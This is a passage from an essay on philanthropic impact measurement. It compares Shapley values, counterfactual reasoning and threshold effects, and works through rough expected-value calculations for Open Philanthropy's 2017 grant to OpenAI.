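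One of Manheim's readers replied that the first mistake comes from a false prediction. A funder who expects the other two to drop out should calculate a benefit of 50, not 12.5. Funders with the same goals could also agree among themselves to pay for two teams. Manheim accepted that the Shapley value is sometimes the wrong tool, but thought large funders could rarely assume that everyone else's plans were fixed.

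The case of two funders has the same problem. Each gets a Shapley value of 50 whether either was enough or both were needed. But if either is enough, one of them should leave and spend its money elsewhere, and if both are needed, neither can leave without losing the result. To decide what to do, A needs to estimate the probability that B will pay, just as a developer deciding whether to hold back a model needs to predict its rivals:

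| Chance that B pays | Value of A's grant if either is enough | Value of A's grant if both are needed |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90 | 10 |
| 50% | 50 | 50 |
| 90% | 10 | 90 |

If the grant costs A 30 and B is 90% likely to pay, A should keep its money in the first case and pay in the second. The Shapley value matches only the middle row.

Choosing by Shapley value can also lead Alice to the wrong decision. If Bob has already paid his $1,000 into the joint project and can't get it back, Alice should join him, because the total will be 15 instead of 10. But her Shapley value is still higher if she leaves, at 10 rather than 7.5. The philosopher Toby Ord has suggested using the measure only while the other people's decisions are still open.

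The division of credit also depends on who counts as a contributor. If the laboratory that does the work is included, the two cases no longer give the same result. When either funder is enough, the laboratory gets 67 and each funder gets 17. When both are needed, all three get 33. But funders who relied on these figures would still make the wrong decision. If a grant costs 30, both would now decline to fund the project that needs only one of them, and it would get no money.

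Sempere gives another example, in which a charity spends $100,000 on vaccination reminders and half a million more people get vaccinated. If the government counts as one contributor, the charity gets credit for half of those people, at a cost of $0.40 each. If it counts as ten agencies that were all necessary, the charity gets an eleventh of the credit and the cost rises to $2.20 each, even though the charity did the same work.

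The Shapley value also doesn't show who paid. In another of Sempere's examples, the Against Malaria Foundation spends $1 million on bed nets. If it hadn't, the British government's aid department would have spent $500,000 on them, and the department has no other use for that money. The foundation gets $750,000 of the credit and the department gets $250,000, although the department bought no nets. That split might be a reasonable reward for being ready to help, but it would mislead anyone who wanted to know who paid for the nets.

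The degree of responsibility used for the Senate vote does distinguish the two cases of joint funding, since each funder scores 1/2 if either alone was enough and 1 if both were needed. But neither it nor the Shapley value measures what another grant would achieve. The Shapley value is better suited to dividing a prize or writing a joint annual report, where the funders have already acted and want shares that add up to the total.

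### When benefits come in lumps

Even a single funder can misjudge a grant if it assumes that benefits rise smoothly with money. In *Better vaguely right than precisely wrong in effective altruism*, Côté and Steuwer (2022) accuse charity evaluators of doing this, at least in their work on global poverty. The evaluators work out how much good a charity's past spending did per dollar and predict that the next dollar will do about as much. Côté and Steuwer call this "myopic marginalism". This method works for bed nets, because the next net does about as much good as the last one.

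It fails when nothing happens until the effort reaches a certain size. In one of their examples, a farmer needs two people to lift a heavy rock. One worker alone achieves nothing, so a farmer who judges the next worker by the first will never hire anyone. They think campaigns against harmful customs often work the same way. Foot-binding in China lasted a thousand years, then ended within a generation once a large enough minority had given it up. Persuading the first few families brought them little benefit and may have harmed their daughters' chances of marriage, but persuading the family that brought the minority to that size helped everyone.

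The usual reply is that a funder can multiply the chance of reaching the threshold by the value of reaching it. Suppose a campaign's success is worth $50 million and will take between $1 million and $10 million of spending, with each whole number of millions equally likely. The first million has a 10% chance of being enough, so its expected value is $5 million. If the campaign has spent $4 million without success, six possibilities remain, and the next million has an expected value of 1/6 × $50 million, or about $8.3 million, although an evaluator who looked only at past returns would have predicted zero.

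This calculation needs a probability for each possible threshold, and Côté and Steuwer doubt that funders can estimate these reliably. If the example also includes a 50% chance that no amount up to $10 million will work, the next million after the $4 million failure is worth only about $3.1 million. They would raise the same objection to the Shapley value, which requires knowing what groups of donors of every size would achieve. They conclude that donors may reasonably choose either the well-measured charity or the uncertain campaign. That seems too permissive when even a rough estimate strongly favours one of them, as Côté and Steuwer accept can sometimes happen.

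Open Philanthropy said it would spend a lot for a small chance of a very large effect, and its case for the OpenAI grant did not rely on past returns per dollar. But the board seat that came with the grant could not be divided, though Moskovitz recalled that Altman had invited Open Philanthropy to take part rather than offering to sell it a seat. If $10 million would have been enough to get the seat, the other $20 million bought no more influence on the board, and the grant's average return per dollar would hide that.

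### How funders estimate impact now

In May 2025, global health and wellbeing staff at Open Philanthropy (2025) explained how the organisation uses back-of-the-envelope calculations, which are rough numerical models of a grant's expected return. Their examples included a trial of statins for tuberculosis and better conditions for chickens. After Open Philanthropy changed its name to Coefficient Giving, it announced a fuller guide to the method. According to the encyclopedia article *Coefficient Giving*, the organisation tries to make the last dollar it spends in each area do equal good.

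Open Philanthropy's AI team has published much less about how it estimates impact. The 2017 page on OpenAI was unusually long, which Open Philanthropy attributed to the grant's size and structure, but its *SeedAI — General Support*, from March 2025, describes in about a sentence a $1.6 million grant for work that includes AI testing policy.

Funders who calculate expected return can still count the same benefit twice. Suppose two funders can each get $8 of benefit per dollar elsewhere, and a project worth $10 million needs $1 million from each. Each calculates a return of $10 per dollar and pays. Together they have spent $2 million for $10 million of benefit, or $5 per dollar, when they could have produced $16 million elsewhere. But if one has already paid and can't withdraw, $10 per dollar is the right figure for the other. The calculation therefore needs to include who else might pay, whether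 they have decided, and the combined return on everyone's money.

The 2017 page did include some of the right questions. Open Philanthropy planned to ask whether the partnership had made a concrete difference to what OpenAI did, that is, whether OpenAI would have acted differently without the board seat. But its test for renewing the grant was looser. It would ask whether OpenAI seemed to be a significant force for reducing AI risk, "and/or" whether Open Philanthropy's involvement was helping it become one. OpenAI could have passed the first part even if the grant had changed nothing.

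Here is what a rough calculation for the 2017 grant might look like, with invented values:

| Part of the calculation | Value |
|---|---|
| Extra $10 million for OpenAI, if each dollar does 50 cents of net harm by speeding up AI | −$5 million |
| $20 million that other donors can spend elsewhere, at $1 of benefit per dollar | +$20 million |
| Best other use of Open Philanthropy's $30 million, at $2 of benefit per dollar | −$60 million |
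| Total before counting the seat | −$45 million |

The seat would have to be worth at least $45 million for the grant to be a good choice. If a better decision would be worth $5 billion, a 0.9% chance of the seat leading to it would be enough. If another director would have secured the same decision half the time, Karnofsky would need a 1.8% chance of securing it. The estimated value of the grant therefore depends mostly on how likely he was to change a major decision, and Open Philanthropy gave no figure for that in 2017.
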